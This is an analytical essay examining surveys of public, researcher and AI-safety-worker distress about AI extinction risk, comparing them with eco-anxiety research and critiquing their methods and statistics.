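In spring 2026, 23% of Americans ticked "scared" on a list of feelings about AI. Anyone frightened of extinction from AI would presumably have ticked it, so 23% is a rough upper limit on how many had that fear. The real share was probably well below it, since many of those people must have been thinking of their jobs or of faked videos. The figure misses people who felt only guilt, grief or hopelessness, which weren't on the list, and the September news may have frightened more people since. It also doesn't distinguish people who are scared every day from those who were scared once, while reading an article.

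Polls about worry over AI in general have larger samples, but they don't measure worry about extinction any more directly. Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 American adults on 22–28 June 2026 how the "increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made them feel. Of these, 52% were more concerned than excited, up from 50% a year earlier, while 9% were more excited than concerned and 37% were equally concerned and excited. In *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, McClain and Park (2026) write that concern is still rising among young adults, and they connect it with jobs.

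Some surveys use words that sound more clinical. In June 2026, Verasight asked 1,690 adults whether they agreed with the statement "I feel anxious about the rise of AI" (*AI leaves more Americans anxious than excited*, 2026). This wording is closer to distress than Pew's question, but people often say they are anxious about something when they mean that they disapprove of it or would rather it didn't happen. Some respondents also tend to agree with any statement they are shown.

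The American Psychological Association's annual survey, *Stress in America*, has a similar problem, because people can name AI as a source of stress without being under much stress. MediaPost's *Americans Are Stressed Out By Societal Discord, Technology, Loneliness* reported that 57% of more than 3,000 adults in the 2025 edition said the rise of AI was a significant source of stress, up from 49% a year before. AI can also be a comfort. *APA survey finds U.S. adults report stress, social withdrawal and AI* (Keating, 2026) lists the use of AI for support among the main findings of the 2026 edition, which surveyed 3,132 adults.

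The American Psychiatric Association's *Annual Mental Health Poll Finds Americans Anxious About Current Events* (2026) reports that current events and paying the bills tied as the leading sources of anxiety, at 62% each. Concern about emerging technology had risen over the year but ranked below both.

Therapy companies also publish figures. KIRO 7's *1 in 4 Americans are anxious about AI* (2026) was written for one such company, Thriveworks, and recommends ways of coping. Its figure is close to YouGov's 23%, but Thriveworks benefits if people think their unease needs treatment, so it is better not to rely on the figure.

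None of these polls measured impairment from fear of extinction. A pollster could easily ask on how many days in the past month thoughts about AI ending humanity had kept someone from sleeping, working or seeing friends, and then ask the same about money or illness for comparison. The answers would be far more informative about mental health than another question about how concerned people are, though they wouldn't amount to diagnoses.

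### The survey that found fear of death in 96% of people

One study seems to show near-universal distress. In *Existential anxiety about artificial intelligence (AI)*, Alkhalifah, Bedaiwi and colleagues (2024) surveyed 300 people in Saudi Arabia between July and December 2023. They reported that 96% feared death "in the context of rapid AI advancements". They also reported anxiety about meaninglessness in 92.7% and guilt in 87.7%.

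Alkhalifah and colleagues used the Existential Anxiety Questionnaire, which has 13 yes-or-no items based on Tillich's account of anxiety about death, fate, guilt and meaning. A typical item is "I often think about death, and this causes me anxiety." None of the original items mentions AI. The researchers added the words "In terms of recent Artificial intelligence development" before each item and changed nothing else.

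Those added words can't show that AI causes the anxiety. Someone who has been afraid of dying since childhood would truthfully answer yes to the item about death, whether or not it mentioned AI. If all 300 people had been just as anxious in 2019, the results would look the same. Alkhalifah and colleagues needed a comparison group, such as a random half of the participants who got the questionnaire without the extra words. If both halves had answered alike, mentioning AI would have made no difference. Even a clear difference would only have shown how people's answers change when a question about death reminds them of AI.

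Of the 300 participants, 143 said they were not aware of recent developments in AI such as ChatGPT. Only 12 of the 300 did not count as fearing death, so at least 131 people counted as afraid of death in the context of AI advances they said they were not aware of.

The 96% is also higher than the answers justify. It seems to include everyone who showed anxiety on either of two items about death. On one, 90.3% said they often thought anxiously about death. On the other, 38.3% said they weren't anxious about death because they were prepared for it. If the 96% was calculated this way, 103 participants contradicted themselves by giving both answers, and only 56% showed anxiety on both items.

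The published table also shows that 82.3% of participants said no to "I know life has meaning", and that 87.3% often felt anxious because they felt condemned. These figures are hard to believe for any general population, especially for a sample that excluded people with a diagnosed mental disorder. Participants may have found the items confusing, since the survey was in English and the added words make some items very odd.

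Somebody may also have swapped the yes and no columns. If so, 82.3% would know that life has meaning and 9.7% would often think anxiously about death, which is much easier to believe. This is a guess, but the paper mixes up labels elsewhere. One table has 211 single people, 7 engaged and 76 married, and another has 211 married, 7 single and 76 engaged.

The sample would have been a weak basis for a national estimate anyway, because the researchers recruited whoever answered on social media, and about three quarters of the participants were 30 or younger. The questionnaire measures existential anxiety, which can be high in people who feel no distress about human extinction.

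### Eco-anxiety as a comparison

Distress about climate change is the nearest well-studied comparison. Gallè, Valeriani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Presence of Eco-Anxiety in the General Population*, searched four databases and found 69 articles published between 2020 and 2025 that measured eco-anxiety with validated questionnaires. In a meta-analysis, they pooled the results of 60 of these studies, with more than 65,000 participants, into one estimate.

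The studies used questionnaires with different scoring, so Gallè and colleagues converted every score to a scale from 0, the lowest possible, to 100, the highest. The pooled average was about 34 or 35, which they call moderate. That is equivalent to an average answer of about 2.4 on a questionnaire with answers from 1 to 5. As in YouGov's poll on AI, women tended to score higher than men.

An average score of 35 could come from a population in which everybody scores 35, or from one in which 35% of people score 100 and the rest score 0, so it doesn't mean that 35% of people have eco-anxiety. Mental health services would need to prepare very differently for these two populations.

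The studies' averages also varied so widely, from 1 to 82.5, that the overall average describes few of them. Gallè and colleagues calculated that a new study of the same kind would probably get an average between 13 and 55, a range from hardly any eco-anxiety to a fair amount. More than 95% of the variation between studies reflected real differences in questionnaires, countries and kinds of participant, rather than chance in who was sampled.

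The results clearly depended on the questionnaire. Studies using the Climate Anxiety Scale averaged about 40, those using the Hogg Eco-Anxiety Scale about 46, and the two using the Eco-Anxiety Questionnaire about 51. The overall average should lie between the lowest and highest of these figures, but it is lower than all three. There may be an error in the analysis, which is another reason not to rely on the exact number.

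A prevalence figure for eco-anxiety wouldn't apply to AI anyway. Many people have already been through a heatwave or flood that they blame on climate change, but they can only imagine extinction from AI. Eco-anxiety also includes distress about dying forests and rising seas, which people can feel without expecting humanity to die out. Distress about AI will probably be hard to measure too. Dozens of studies with validated questionnaires haven't settled how common eco-anxiety is, so a first survey of distress about extinction from AI is unlikely to settle how common that is.

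## How common is it among people who work on these risks?

In a small 2026 survey of people who work on existential risks and other large global problems, most respondents found the work psychologically hard, but very few seemed to have an anxiety disorder or depression. The respondents were self-selected, and some work on problems unrelated to extinction. Much larger surveys of AI researchers cover what they think about AI but include little about how they feel. The most careful measurements of distress come from climate research.

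### Greenberg's survey

Spencer Greenberg's team ran the 2026 survey to prepare for his podcast conversation with Luisa Rodriguez. The respondents worked on existential risks (including AI), on factory farming, or on building the effective altruism community, whose members try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. Most were between 25 and 45 and had been in their field for less than ten years. Each question got between 60 and 110 answers, because some questions were optional and some people did not finish the survey. A written summary of the episode, *Spencer Greenberg on staying sane while trying to save the world* (80000_Hours, 2026), gives the sample size as about 80.

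The team gave respondents a list of psychological challenges and asked which ones they faced. The median respondent picked six.

| Challenge | Share who picked it |
|---|---|
| Trouble switching off from work | 68% |
| Impostor syndrome | 60% |
| Burnout | 59% |
| Guilt | 56% |
| Anxiety or worry | 54% |
| Loneliness or isolation | 32% |
| Hopelessness or depression | 29% |
| Relationship difficulties | 28% |
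| Fear of death | 22% |

In the 80,000 Hours episode, Greenberg added that 52% thought these challenges hurt their effectiveness at least moderately and that 45% had considered cutting back or leaving.

These numbers are high, but they mostly describe trouble with work. The 54% have anxiety or worry "around their work", which could be about human extinction or about a grant application. Fear of death is probably the item closest to fear of extinction, and it is the least common of the nine. Even that item covers the respondent's own death and the deaths of loved ones from any cause. But other items can also include distress about existential risk. For example, a respondent who feels guilty about taking a day off while humanity is in danger would have ticked "guilt". So the share of respondents with distress about existential risk could be well above 22% or well below 54%.

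Offering a list probably raised the numbers. When the team asked people to describe their challenges in their own words, about 9% mentioned fear of death, compared with the 22% who ticked it. About 13% mentioned loneliness or relationship problems, whereas 32% had ticked loneliness and 28% relationship problems. Some people presumably recognised a real problem only when they saw it on the list, and others may have ticked problems that rarely bother them. Greenberg pointed out that the most common challenges weren't necessarily the most severe. The median of six also depends on the length of the list, since people tend to tick more items when more are offered.

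### How much 80 people can show

Even if the 80 respondents were a random sample, the 54% who reported anxiety or worry would have a margin of error of about 11 points, so the true share could be anywhere from 43% to 65%. For a question that only 60 people answered, the margin would be about 13 points. The order of the challenges isn't reliable either, because impostor syndrome is only six points ahead of anxiety, a difference of about five people.

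The sample also wasn't random, which is a bigger problem. People who find their work distressing have more reason to fill in a survey about that distress. Suppose 1,000 people saw the invitation and 300 of them were anxious about their work. If 43 of those 300 replied, along with 37 of the other 700, the team would find anxiety in 54% of its 80 respondents, although the true share was 30%. Recruiting more people in the same way would reduce the margin of error but not the bias.

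The survey could also underestimate how common distress is. People with severe burnout may not feel like answering optional questions about it, and those who left the field because of their distress were presumably not in the sample. No one can reliably say which bias is larger here, but in surveys of this kind, enthusiasm for the topic usually affects who responds more than exhaustion does.

The figures are even harder to apply to AI because they cover a mixture of causes. Neither the episode nor the summary breaks down the answers by cause, so the AI safety researchers among the respondents could be better or worse off than the rest.

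### "Very few" with a disorder

Greenberg said that very few respondents had what one might call a clinical disorder, such as generalised anxiety disorder or major depression. This surprised Rodriguez, because so many had thought about leaving, and she wondered whether the two questionnaires had missed what makes the work hard. Greenberg replied that the two disorders are particular patterns of symptoms, and that people can struggle a great deal without having either.

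He is right about that, but the finding is hard to interpret because neither of them named the questionnaires, gave a cut-off or said how many people "very few" was. Suppose the anxiety questionnaire was the GAD-7 with the usual cut-off of 10. Among the clinic patients on whom Spitzer and colleagues tested it, 18% of those without GAD scored 10 or more. At that rate, about 14 of 80 people with no disorder would score that high. The number would be lower in a group healthier than those patients, but if only two or three respondents scored 10 or more, the group was doing remarkably well given that half of it reported anxiety. With a cut-off of 15, the same calculation gives only about four high scores among 80 people with no disorder, so "very few" would be unremarkable.

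A low score on whichever questionnaire the team used doesn't rule out distress about existential risk. The GAD-7, for instance, doesn't measure guilt or poor sleep. The summary describes the typical problem as "chronic strain", in which people still function but struggle to rest, stay motivated and limit their work. That seems a fair description of the answers, though it doesn't explain what causes the strain.

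### Is it the subject or the job?

In August 2026, effective altruists argued online about Greenberg's figures. Some took them as evidence that working on AI safety is unusually hard on people because the stakes are so high. A critic replied that the field might simply have recreated a familiar kind of workplace, with long hours, poor boundaries, competition for status, uncertain careers and people willing to sacrifice other parts of their lives to succeed. The critic accepted that the danger itself must cause some of the distress, but pointed out that this explanation is flattering because it attributes people's exhaustion to concern for humanity rather than to short contracts and ambitious bosses.

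The critic used a chatbot to collect figures on early-career academics, who seemed about as badly off, but the original studies are less comparable than they appear.

The most comparable results are about leaving. In Nature's survey of more than 7,600 postdoctoral researchers around the world (Nature, 2020), 51% had considered leaving research because of mental health concerns related to their work. In Greenberg's survey, 45% had considered leaving or cutting back. But cutting back is a much smaller step than leaving, and the postdocs answered in the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, when six in ten thought the pandemic had damaged their career prospects.

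For trouble switching off, the critic offered a 2019 survey of 6,320 PhD students, also by Nature, in which 78% put work–life balance among their top five concerns. This can't be compared with the 68% who said they had trouble switching off, because someone can rank work–life balance among their top five concerns without being very worried about it. *Suicide in Chinese Graduate Students*, a research review, gives a more useful result from the same Nature survey, because it concerns a definite action. About 36% of respondents outside China, and 40% of the 690 in China, had sought help for anxiety or depression caused by their PhD. It would be good to know how many of Greenberg's respondents had sought help for anxiety or depression.

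The figures for impostor feelings and loneliness come from small studies. Of 302 PhD students in Australia, 42% often had impostor thoughts, compared with 60% in Greenberg's survey. Of 222 doctoral researchers in the Berlin area, 24% were severely lonely, compared with 32% in Greenberg's survey who ticked loneliness or isolation. The Berlin researchers answered during the pandemic, and severe loneliness is a stricter criterion than ticking an item on a list.

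Better data exist on anxiety and depression. Satinsky, Kimura and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of depression, anxiety, and suicidal ideation*, pooled nine studies of anxiety with 15,626 PhD students, and 16 studies of depression with 23,469. They estimated that 17% had clinically significant symptoms of anxiety and 24% had those of depression. Many students have both, so adding the two figures would overstate how many have at least one. Satinsky and colleagues warn that screening questionnaires find roughly twice as many cases of depression as interviews do.

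Other studies give much higher figures. Berry reports that more than a third of doctoral researchers in a 2021 survey across the UK reached the threshold on the GAD-7. *Exploring relationships between self-compassion, impostor phenomenon, and mental health among doctoral students*, a study of 1,225 people in the United States, found a similar rate of anxiety and far more depression.

| Doctoral students who scored above a cut-off | Anxiety | Depression |
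|---|---|---|
| Satinsky and colleagues, pooled studies | 17% | 24% |
| UK survey presented by Berry | 35.7% | 33.4% |
| US study of 1,225 students | 33.8% | 57.3% |

These figures vary so widely that either side can find a study that supports it. None of them is comparable to the 54% of Greenberg's respondents who ticked "anxiety or worry", because a student reaches the threshold on a questionnaire only by reporting several symptoms or frequent ones, while a respondent could tick the box after one bad week. It is fairer to compare them with the results of Greenberg's own two questionnaires, on which very few people seemed to have a disorder. By that measure his respondents look healthier than PhD students, though it is impossible to tell by how much without the actual number.

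### The argument over insecure jobs

Someone else in the dispute thought the comparison with academia supported the opposite conclusion. Academics have poor pay, too many competitors and little job security, whereas AI safety is fairly well funded. If people in AI safety are just as distressed without those pressures, something else must be distressing them, most obviously the prospect of catastrophe.

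The argument is valid, but its premise may be false. The critic answered that many people in AI safety live on short fellowships and grants. By one estimate, AI safety organisations had about 1,100 full-time staff in 2025, though the true number was probably higher. Training programmes expected to offer between 2,000 and 2,500 research fellowships in 2026, many lasting three to five months or less, whereas a postdoc's contract usually lasts at least a year. The number of fellowships can't be compared directly with the number of staff, because one person can hold two short fellowships in a year. Still, many people in the field will clearly need to apply for something else soon.

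Some of the critic's other evidence was thin. For instance, 17% of one group from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, were unemployed five months after an extension of the programme, but that was only three of 18 people. The critic also conceded that some fellowships pay well, so low pay is a weaker explanation than insecurity.

There is decent evidence that ordinary features of a research career are associated with distress. *Personal, social and relational predictors of UK postgraduate researcher mental health problems* links higher anxiety and depression to longer weekly working hours, impostor thoughts, perfectionism, loneliness and worse relationships with supervisors. None of these requires a belief that the world may end. These are correlations, so distress could be partly the cause. For example, an anxious student may take longer over the same work, and a depressed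 one may see less of other people.

Both explanations can be true of the same person. Another participant in the dispute observed that people join the field because they believe the stakes are enormous, and that the same belief makes them work hard and feel stressed. A researcher who works until midnight because she thinks AI might kill everyone is suffering from both long hours and distress about existential risk. Cutting her hours might help even if the danger stayed the same. But she might spend the free evening feeling guilty, which would be less likely if her work had lower stakes.

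Similar rates of distress in two fields don't show that the distress has the same cause. A more informative study would compare researchers who have the same contracts and hours but differ in how likely they think a catastrophe is. For now, ordinary job stress seems to explain the most common complaints well, since people in all sorts of demanding jobs burn out, feel like impostors and check their email at dinner. It is a weaker explanation for fear of death, or for the feeling that no amount of work is enough because the whole world needs help.

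### What AI researchers worry about

Most AI researchers don't work on catastrophic risks, so they are a different population from Greenberg's respondents. Surveys of AI researchers give very different impressions of how worried they are.

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, report the largest of these surveys. In June and July 2024 the team, based at University College London, emailed 99,516 people who had written papers on AI and related subjects, and analysed 4,260 completed responses. They included an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 3,718 people who answered it, only 3.4%, or about 126 people, named existential risk. More named malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) or the effect on jobs (7.1%).

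Some answers close to existential risk were put in other categories. Alignment and control were mentioned by 4.0% of people, and humans losing their power or purpose by 1.0%. Together with the existential-risk answers, these make up at most 8.4%, and less if the groups overlap, since the team could give one answer up to three labels. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, says the answers were sorted by hand and acknowledges that subjective judgement shaped the categories. For example, one respondent wrote that AGI was approaching and that we were not ready in terms of safety. The team labelled this "safety", but another reader might well have called it existential risk.

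About half of the researchers thought AGI was inevitable. Of these, 5% worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who didn't think it was inevitable.

A survey by Severin Field (2025), reported in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, gives almost the opposite impression. Field emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning and got 111 responses, two thirds of them from academics. Of those who responded, 77% agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks".

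The 77% of AI experts who agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks are not necessarily all worried about a catastrophe themselves. In the same survey, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated, and 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. At least a fifth of respondents must have agreed both that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and that people overstate them. Someone can hold both views without contradiction, just as someone can believe that engineers should be concerned about bridges collapsing and that newspapers exaggerate how often it happens.

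People can agree with the first statement as a view about professional duty, without feeling anything. The open question from UCL can leave out people who are concerned about a catastrophe, because it allows only one answer. For example, a researcher might think there is a one in ten chance that AI will cause a catastrophe, but see AI-generated misinformation every day. She would probably agree with Field's statement and answer "misinformation" to UCL's question. She would then be among the 77% in Field's survey but not the 3.4% in UCL's, even though her views were the same in both.

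In a third approach, researchers estimate the probability of disaster. A 2023 survey asked 2,778 AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. According to Field, roughly 40% of respondents in the AI Impacts survey, part of the same line of research, put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10%. O'Donovan and colleagues object that such questions treat researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and leave no room for other ways of thinking about risk. That is a reasonable objection to using the answers as forecasts, but they can still show what researchers believe, including how many think extinction is possible. A question about their single greatest worry can't show that.

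The survey teams also have leanings. O'Donovan and colleagues want policymakers to spend less time on speculative future risks, and Field did the survey during a fellowship in AI safety. Both surveys had low response rates, 7.6% for UCL's and about 10% for Field's. Neither survey is enough to conclude that AI researchers are mostly calm about extinction or mostly alarmed by it. UCL's answers also date from the summer of 2024, and AI has improved a great deal since.

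Only about ten of Field's respondents were AI safety researchers. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), their average rating was 1.57 for the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. All nine averages that Field gives for the safety researchers are multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them rated the statements.

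None of these surveys measured distress. Karanam writes that the UCL team asked researchers "what keeps them up at night", but the team didn't ask about sleep. The results do show that Greenberg's respondents are unusual. If most AI researchers don't name extinction as their greatest worry, distress about it is probably much rarer among them than among people who work on preventing it.

### Climate researchers in Chile

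The best comparison with distress about AI comes from climate researchers. In *Climate change anxiety in the scientific community*, Sapiains, Azócar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 249 climate researchers in Chile, 58% of them natural scientists and the rest social scientists. The survey measured distress over climate change itself, how often that distress interfered with everyday life, and general anxiety. Greenberg's team, by contrast, seems to have asked mainly about the difficulties of the work.

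Sapiains and colleagues defined climate change anxiety as emotional distress about the expected effects of climate change, and asked how often participants felt it. The average answer was 3.36 on a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (every day). About 37% said "frequently" and 10% said "every day".

Participants then answered more specific questions from a standard climate anxiety scale, also scored from 1 to 5. Their average score was only 1.94, roughly "almost never". For example, 2.0% said that thinking about climate change always or almost always made it difficult to sleep, and half said it never did. Similarly, 3.6% said their concerns always or almost always got in the way of work or study, though another 26.9% said they sometimes did. More people felt like crying (10.8%) or felt unable to manage their emotions about the subject (10.0%).

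Almost half of these researchers were often distressed about climate change, but few had frequent trouble sleeping or working because of it. Similarly, many of Greenberg's respondents found things hard, but few seemed to have a disorder. The similarity may partly reflect how people answer questions. People can easily say they are frequently distressed by a terrible problem, especially after reading a definition of the distress, but would find it harder to report specific symptoms they haven't had, such as nightmares.

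The study also included a Spanish version of the GAD-7, which had a correlation of 0.47 with the climate anxiety scale and 0.41 with the single question about distress. Researchers who were more anxious in general therefore tended to be more distressed about climate change, but there were many exceptions. The GAD-7 and the climate scale shared about 22% of their variation.

Some of this probably applies to AI safety researchers too. Like climate researchers, they work on frightening projections and may feel that governments ignore them. But Chile has had a long drought, massive fires and floods, so its researchers may be distressed about things that have already happened to them. Many AI safety researchers expect a catastrophe within their own lifetimes and think it could kill everyone, which is a more extreme belief than most climate researchers hold. It is reasonable to expect the same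 rough pattern in AI safety, with distress more common than impairment, but not the same percentages.

The study doesn't show that researching climate change makes people anxious, either, because Sapiains and colleagues surveyed everyone only once and had no comparison group of Chilean researchers in other fields. People who had worked on climate change for more than ten years scored lower than those with less than two years' experience (1.70 against 1.98), and older researchers scored lower than younger ones. Perhaps people learn to cope, or older generations were always less anxious about the climate.

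Another possibility is that the most distressed researchers leave. Distress would then appear to ease with experience even if nobody felt better over time. Most of Greenberg's respondents had less than ten years' experience, so they may be at the stage when people decide whether to stay.

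## Do people who worry about the world also worry more about themselves?

People who worry more about the world usually also worry more about themselves, according to surveys that ask about both. For *The Relationship of Micro and Macro Worries on the Acceptability of Corruption* (2026), Maklasova, Tatarko and Boehnke asked 1,380 Russians to rate how worried they were about 33 things. Some of these were about themselves and people close to them (micro worries), and others were about society (macro worries). The correlation between the two was 0.73, about as high as the one between anxiety and depression scores in Spitzer's study of patients at American clinics. Some of the correlation may just come from people who tend to tick "very worried" whatever the item, but probably not all of it.

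Even with a correlation of 0.73, about a quarter of people who worry more than average about society worry less than average about themselves, if scores on both kinds of worry follow the usual bell curve. The two worries are also linked to different attitudes. Among Russians with the same level of macro worry, those with more micro worry were more tolerant of bribes and favours. Among Russians with the same level of micro worry, those with more macro worry were less tolerant of them.

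### Whom the worry is about

The distinction between micro and macro worries comes from *The Structure and Dynamics of Worry* (1998) by Klaus Boehnke and colleagues. They described each worry by its domain, the part of life it concerns, and its object, whoever might be harmed. In the domain of health, for example, worry about one's own health is a micro worry, while worry about disease in poor countries is a macro worry. They expected the object to matter more for mental health than the domain.

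Researchers compared people's worries with five indicators of mental health in samples from Israel, West Germany and the former East Germany. Micro worry was strongly associated with poor mental health. Macro worry was either unrelated to mental health or associated with slightly better well-being.

In these terms, AI is a domain. An illustrator who fears losing commissions to AI and a student who fears for humanity have worries with the same domain but different objects. Boehnke's results suggest that the illustrator is more likely to be in poor mental health, which is a little surprising because human extinction would be far worse than losing commissions.

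One explanation is that people who feel well have more attention to spare for the world. Someone who is depressed or can't pay the rent may not have the energy to worry about society. If so, macro worry would be partly a result of good mental health, and worrying more about the world wouldn't make anyone feel better.

What people worry about is also related to their values. Schwartz, Sagiv and Boehnke, in *Worries and Values* (2000), studied 1,441 people in seven samples. People who gave priority to the welfare of others had more macro worry and less micro worry, while those who gave priority to power or pleasure had more micro worry and less macro worry. The researchers suggested that people notice threats to the things they value. Values explained macro worry much better than micro worry, perhaps because nearly everyone cares about their own health and income.

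Countries differ in a similar way. *National Differences in Micro and Macro Worry* (Schwartz and Melech, 2000) compared 14 nations and found that human rights violations, income inequality and inflation raised micro worry but had little effect on macro worry. Nations whose cultures emphasised equality and harmony had low micro worry and high macro worry, and culture made more difference than living conditions.

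The Russian results fit this only in part. Russians who cared most about other people's welfare worried more about society, as expected, but also slightly more about themselves. This may be because participants who rated one set of values as important tended to rate the others as important too.

People who choose to work on existential risks presumably care a lot about the welfare of others, so they should have plenty of macro worry without being especially worried about themselves. The low rate of fear of death in Greenberg's survey is consistent with this, though not all of his respondents worked on risks that could kill them.

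### People who habitually worry about the environment

Some climate sceptics have described people who worry about global warming as hysterical or neurotic. Verplanken and Roy (2013), in *My Worries Are Rational, Climate Change Is Not*, set out to refute this. They posted a survey on university websites in Europe and the United States, and 132 people completed it. Of these, 110 were university students, and the average age was 26.

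Participants first said how often they had upsetting thoughts about the environment. Everyone except the 12 who said never then listed up to ten such worries and rated how habitual they were, using items such as "I find hard not to do". Twenty participants said they had upsetting thoughts all the time. Participants also filled in the Penn State Worry Questionnaire, which has 16 items such as "My worries overwhelm me" and measures the general, excessive worry typical of GAD.

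Among the 120 people compared, habitual worry about the environment had almost no correlation with pathological worry (r = −0.05). With a sample that small, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.23 to 0.13, so the result is good evidence against a strong link but not against a weak one.

Ecological worry correlated with concern for the environment (0.47), with behaviour such as recycling and taking shorter showers (0.37), and weakly with openness (0.22), a personality trait that includes imagination and curiosity. Habitual worriers were slightly less agreeable (−0.20).

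Verplanken and Roy conclude that habitual ecological worriers are "lacking in any psychopathology", which is too strong. A correlation of zero between ecological and pathological worry means only that these people had about as much pathological worry as everyone else. Pathological worry averaged 3.1 out of 5 in this sample, so some of them must have had a fair amount.

The worries participants listed also seem to have been mostly macro. Of 660 worries, 124 were about global warming, 113 about pollution and 84 about the loss of species. Only 28 were about food shortages or health problems, the category closest to the participants' own survival. A sample of people who feared dying in a famine might have given a different result.

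Verplanken's later paper with Marks and Dobromir, *On the nature of eco-anxiety* (2020), complicates the finding. In its two studies, people who worried more about global warming did score higher on pathological worry. But the link was no longer statistically significant after adjustment for worry about personal issues and about either the world economy or the coronavirus. The simplest reading is that some people worry about everything, global warming included. Among people who worry equally about those other things, those who worry more about global warming don't seem to have more pathological worry.

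Adjusting for personal worry could also hide some of the harm from climate worry. If a woman starts to worry about her house and her children because of what she reads about the climate, part of her personal worry comes from her climate worry, and the adjustment would remove that real effect. Verplanken and colleagues conclude that habitual worry about global warming may be part of a personal dysfunction for some people and a constructive response for many others.

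### Worry and hopelessness

*Motivated by worry, burdened by hopelessness* (Saalwirth, 2026) reports two German studies that distinguished worry about the climate from hopelessness about it. Saalwirth recruited 339 adults for the first study and 313 for the second through mailing lists and social media. Participants answered questions about their worry, hopelessness, emotional well-being over the past four weeks, life satisfaction, and how often they did things such as making personal sacrifices for the environment. In the second study, Saalwirth also divided worry and hopelessness into micro and macro forms.

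The table gives the correlations after adjustment for age and gender.

| | Emotional well-being | Life satisfaction | Climate-friendly behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worry, first study | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.65 |
| Hopelessness, first study | −0.30 | −0.23 | 0.02 |
| Micro worry, second study | −0.19 | −0.05 | 0.44 |
| Macro worry, second study | −0.17 | −0.13 | 0.59 |
| Micro hopelessness, second study | −0.42 | −0.45 | 0.14 |
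| Macro hopelessness, second study | −0.33 | −0.22 | 0.19 |

In the first study, people who worried more about the climate were as happy as people who worried less, and they did much more about it. People who felt hopeless were less happy than others and did about as much about the climate.

The second study had mostly similar results, but worry was weakly linked to lower well-being. Saalwirth judged these links too small to be meaningful, left them out of the final model, and took the model's good fit as support for there being no link. That isn't very convincing, because a model can fit well even if it omits a weak link. An earlier model that kept these links and a few others also fitted slightly better than the same model without them. A safer conclusion is that worry about the climate had little or no relation to well-being, while hopelessness had a clear one.

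Hopelessness about one's own future was more strongly related to well-being than hopelessness about the world. As the table shows, hopelessness about the world went with lower well-being when considered separately. When Saalwirth put both into one model, which in effect compares people who are equally hopeless about their own futures, hopelessness about the world predicted slightly better emotional well-being. Most people who are hopeless about one are also fairly hopeless about the other, so this small adjusted result is weak evidence that hopelessness about the world improves well-being.

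Participants were also less hopeless about their own future than about the world, with average scores of 2.43 and 3.22 on a scale from 1 to 7. Many Germans apparently expect climate change to go badly but their own lives to go reasonably well.

### The same forecast, different feelings

Saalwirth uses the appraisal theory of emotion, developed by Smith, Lazarus and Kirby, to explain the difference between worry and hopelessness. According to this theory, an emotion depends on how a person judges a situation. In the primary appraisal, they judge whether it matters to them and whether it fits what they want. In the secondary appraisal, they judge whether they can cope, by changing the situation or by adjusting to it.

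Worry, anxiety and hopelessness all start from the judgement that something important is going badly. A worried person is unsure whether they can cope but thinks they may be able to do something. An anxious person doubts that they can cope. A hopeless person sees no way to change the situation or adapt to it, and doesn't expect it to improve.

Suppose two engineers both put the chance of a catastrophe from AI at 80%. The first thinks that better research or a treaty could lower it. She spends her evenings helping a group that campaigns for a treaty, and she has been through bad times and knows she can keep going. The second thinks the companies will race ahead whatever anyone does. He has applied for jobs in AI safety without success, and he can't imagine getting used to the idea of everyone dying. The theory predicts that she will worry but carry on working and that he will feel hopeless,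 a difference that wouldn't show up in a poll that asked only for their probabilities.

The theory's prediction is less clear for someone who puts the chance at 10% and thinks nothing can be done. That person is helpless but still expects things to turn out fine, so they aren't fully hopeless. On Saalwirth's account, they would more likely be anxious.

Some other climate research fits the theory. Lee, Ogunbode and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12,246 people for *Distinguishing climate change worry from state climate anxiety across 32 countries* and found that climate anxiety was more closely related to low well-being than climate worry was. *Eco-anxiety or simply eco-worry*, which used a representative Spanish sample, describes environmental activists as worried rather than anxious. In that sample, people who worried more were more willing to act, and this willingness was linked to greater life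 satisfaction.

Feeling responsible may help too. *Exploring the relationships between worry about climate change* (2024) reports that young people who felt personally responsible for reducing climate change had better well-being on average. Rodriguez and some of Greenberg's respondents, by contrast, described guilt. Perhaps responsibility is easier to bear when people can meet it through actions such as cycling to school than when they feel no amount of work is enough.

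None of this properly tests the theory. Saalwirth didn't measure hopelessness separately from people's sense of whether they could cope, and hopelessness by definition includes a low sense of control. The hopelessness questions were also adapted from a general hopelessness scale, and hopelessness often goes with depression. A depressed person may be hopeless about the climate for the same reason they are hopeless about their career.

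Hopeless participants did about as much for the climate as the others in the first study and slightly more in the second, contrary to the prediction that people who think nothing can be done will do less. Saalwirth suggests that social norms or a sense of moral duty may motivate them. The behaviours were also fairly ordinary, and a person can fly less on principle while expecting the worst. Spending five years on AI safety research takes much more commitment, so hopelessness might well matter more there.

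### Results that point the other way

Several studies have found that people who worry more about the climate tend to feel worse. *Climate-change worry among two cohorts of late adolescents* (Wullenkord and Ojala, 2023) found lower well-being among Swedish pupils who worried more. The study surveyed 321 pupils in 2010 and 480 in 2019–2020, according to *Heightened climate change concerns in adolescents linked to lower life satisfaction* (Hedrih, 2023). Saalwirth notes that the correlation with life satisfaction was weak. Micro worry was most strongly related to well-being, while macro worry was most strongly related to environmental behaviour. The Swedish results therefore support Boehnke's distinction, but they also cast doubt on the idea that climate worry is harmless.

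In Australia, Sciberras and Fernando followed more than 2,200 young people for eight years. ACAMH's *Yes, young people are concerned about climate change* reports that the 13% whose worry about climate change stayed high had more symptoms of depression at 18–19 than those who were moderately worried. Saalwirth cites work by McBride and colleagues in which climate concern predicted a slight increase in symptoms of depression and anxiety but was unrelated to life satisfaction.

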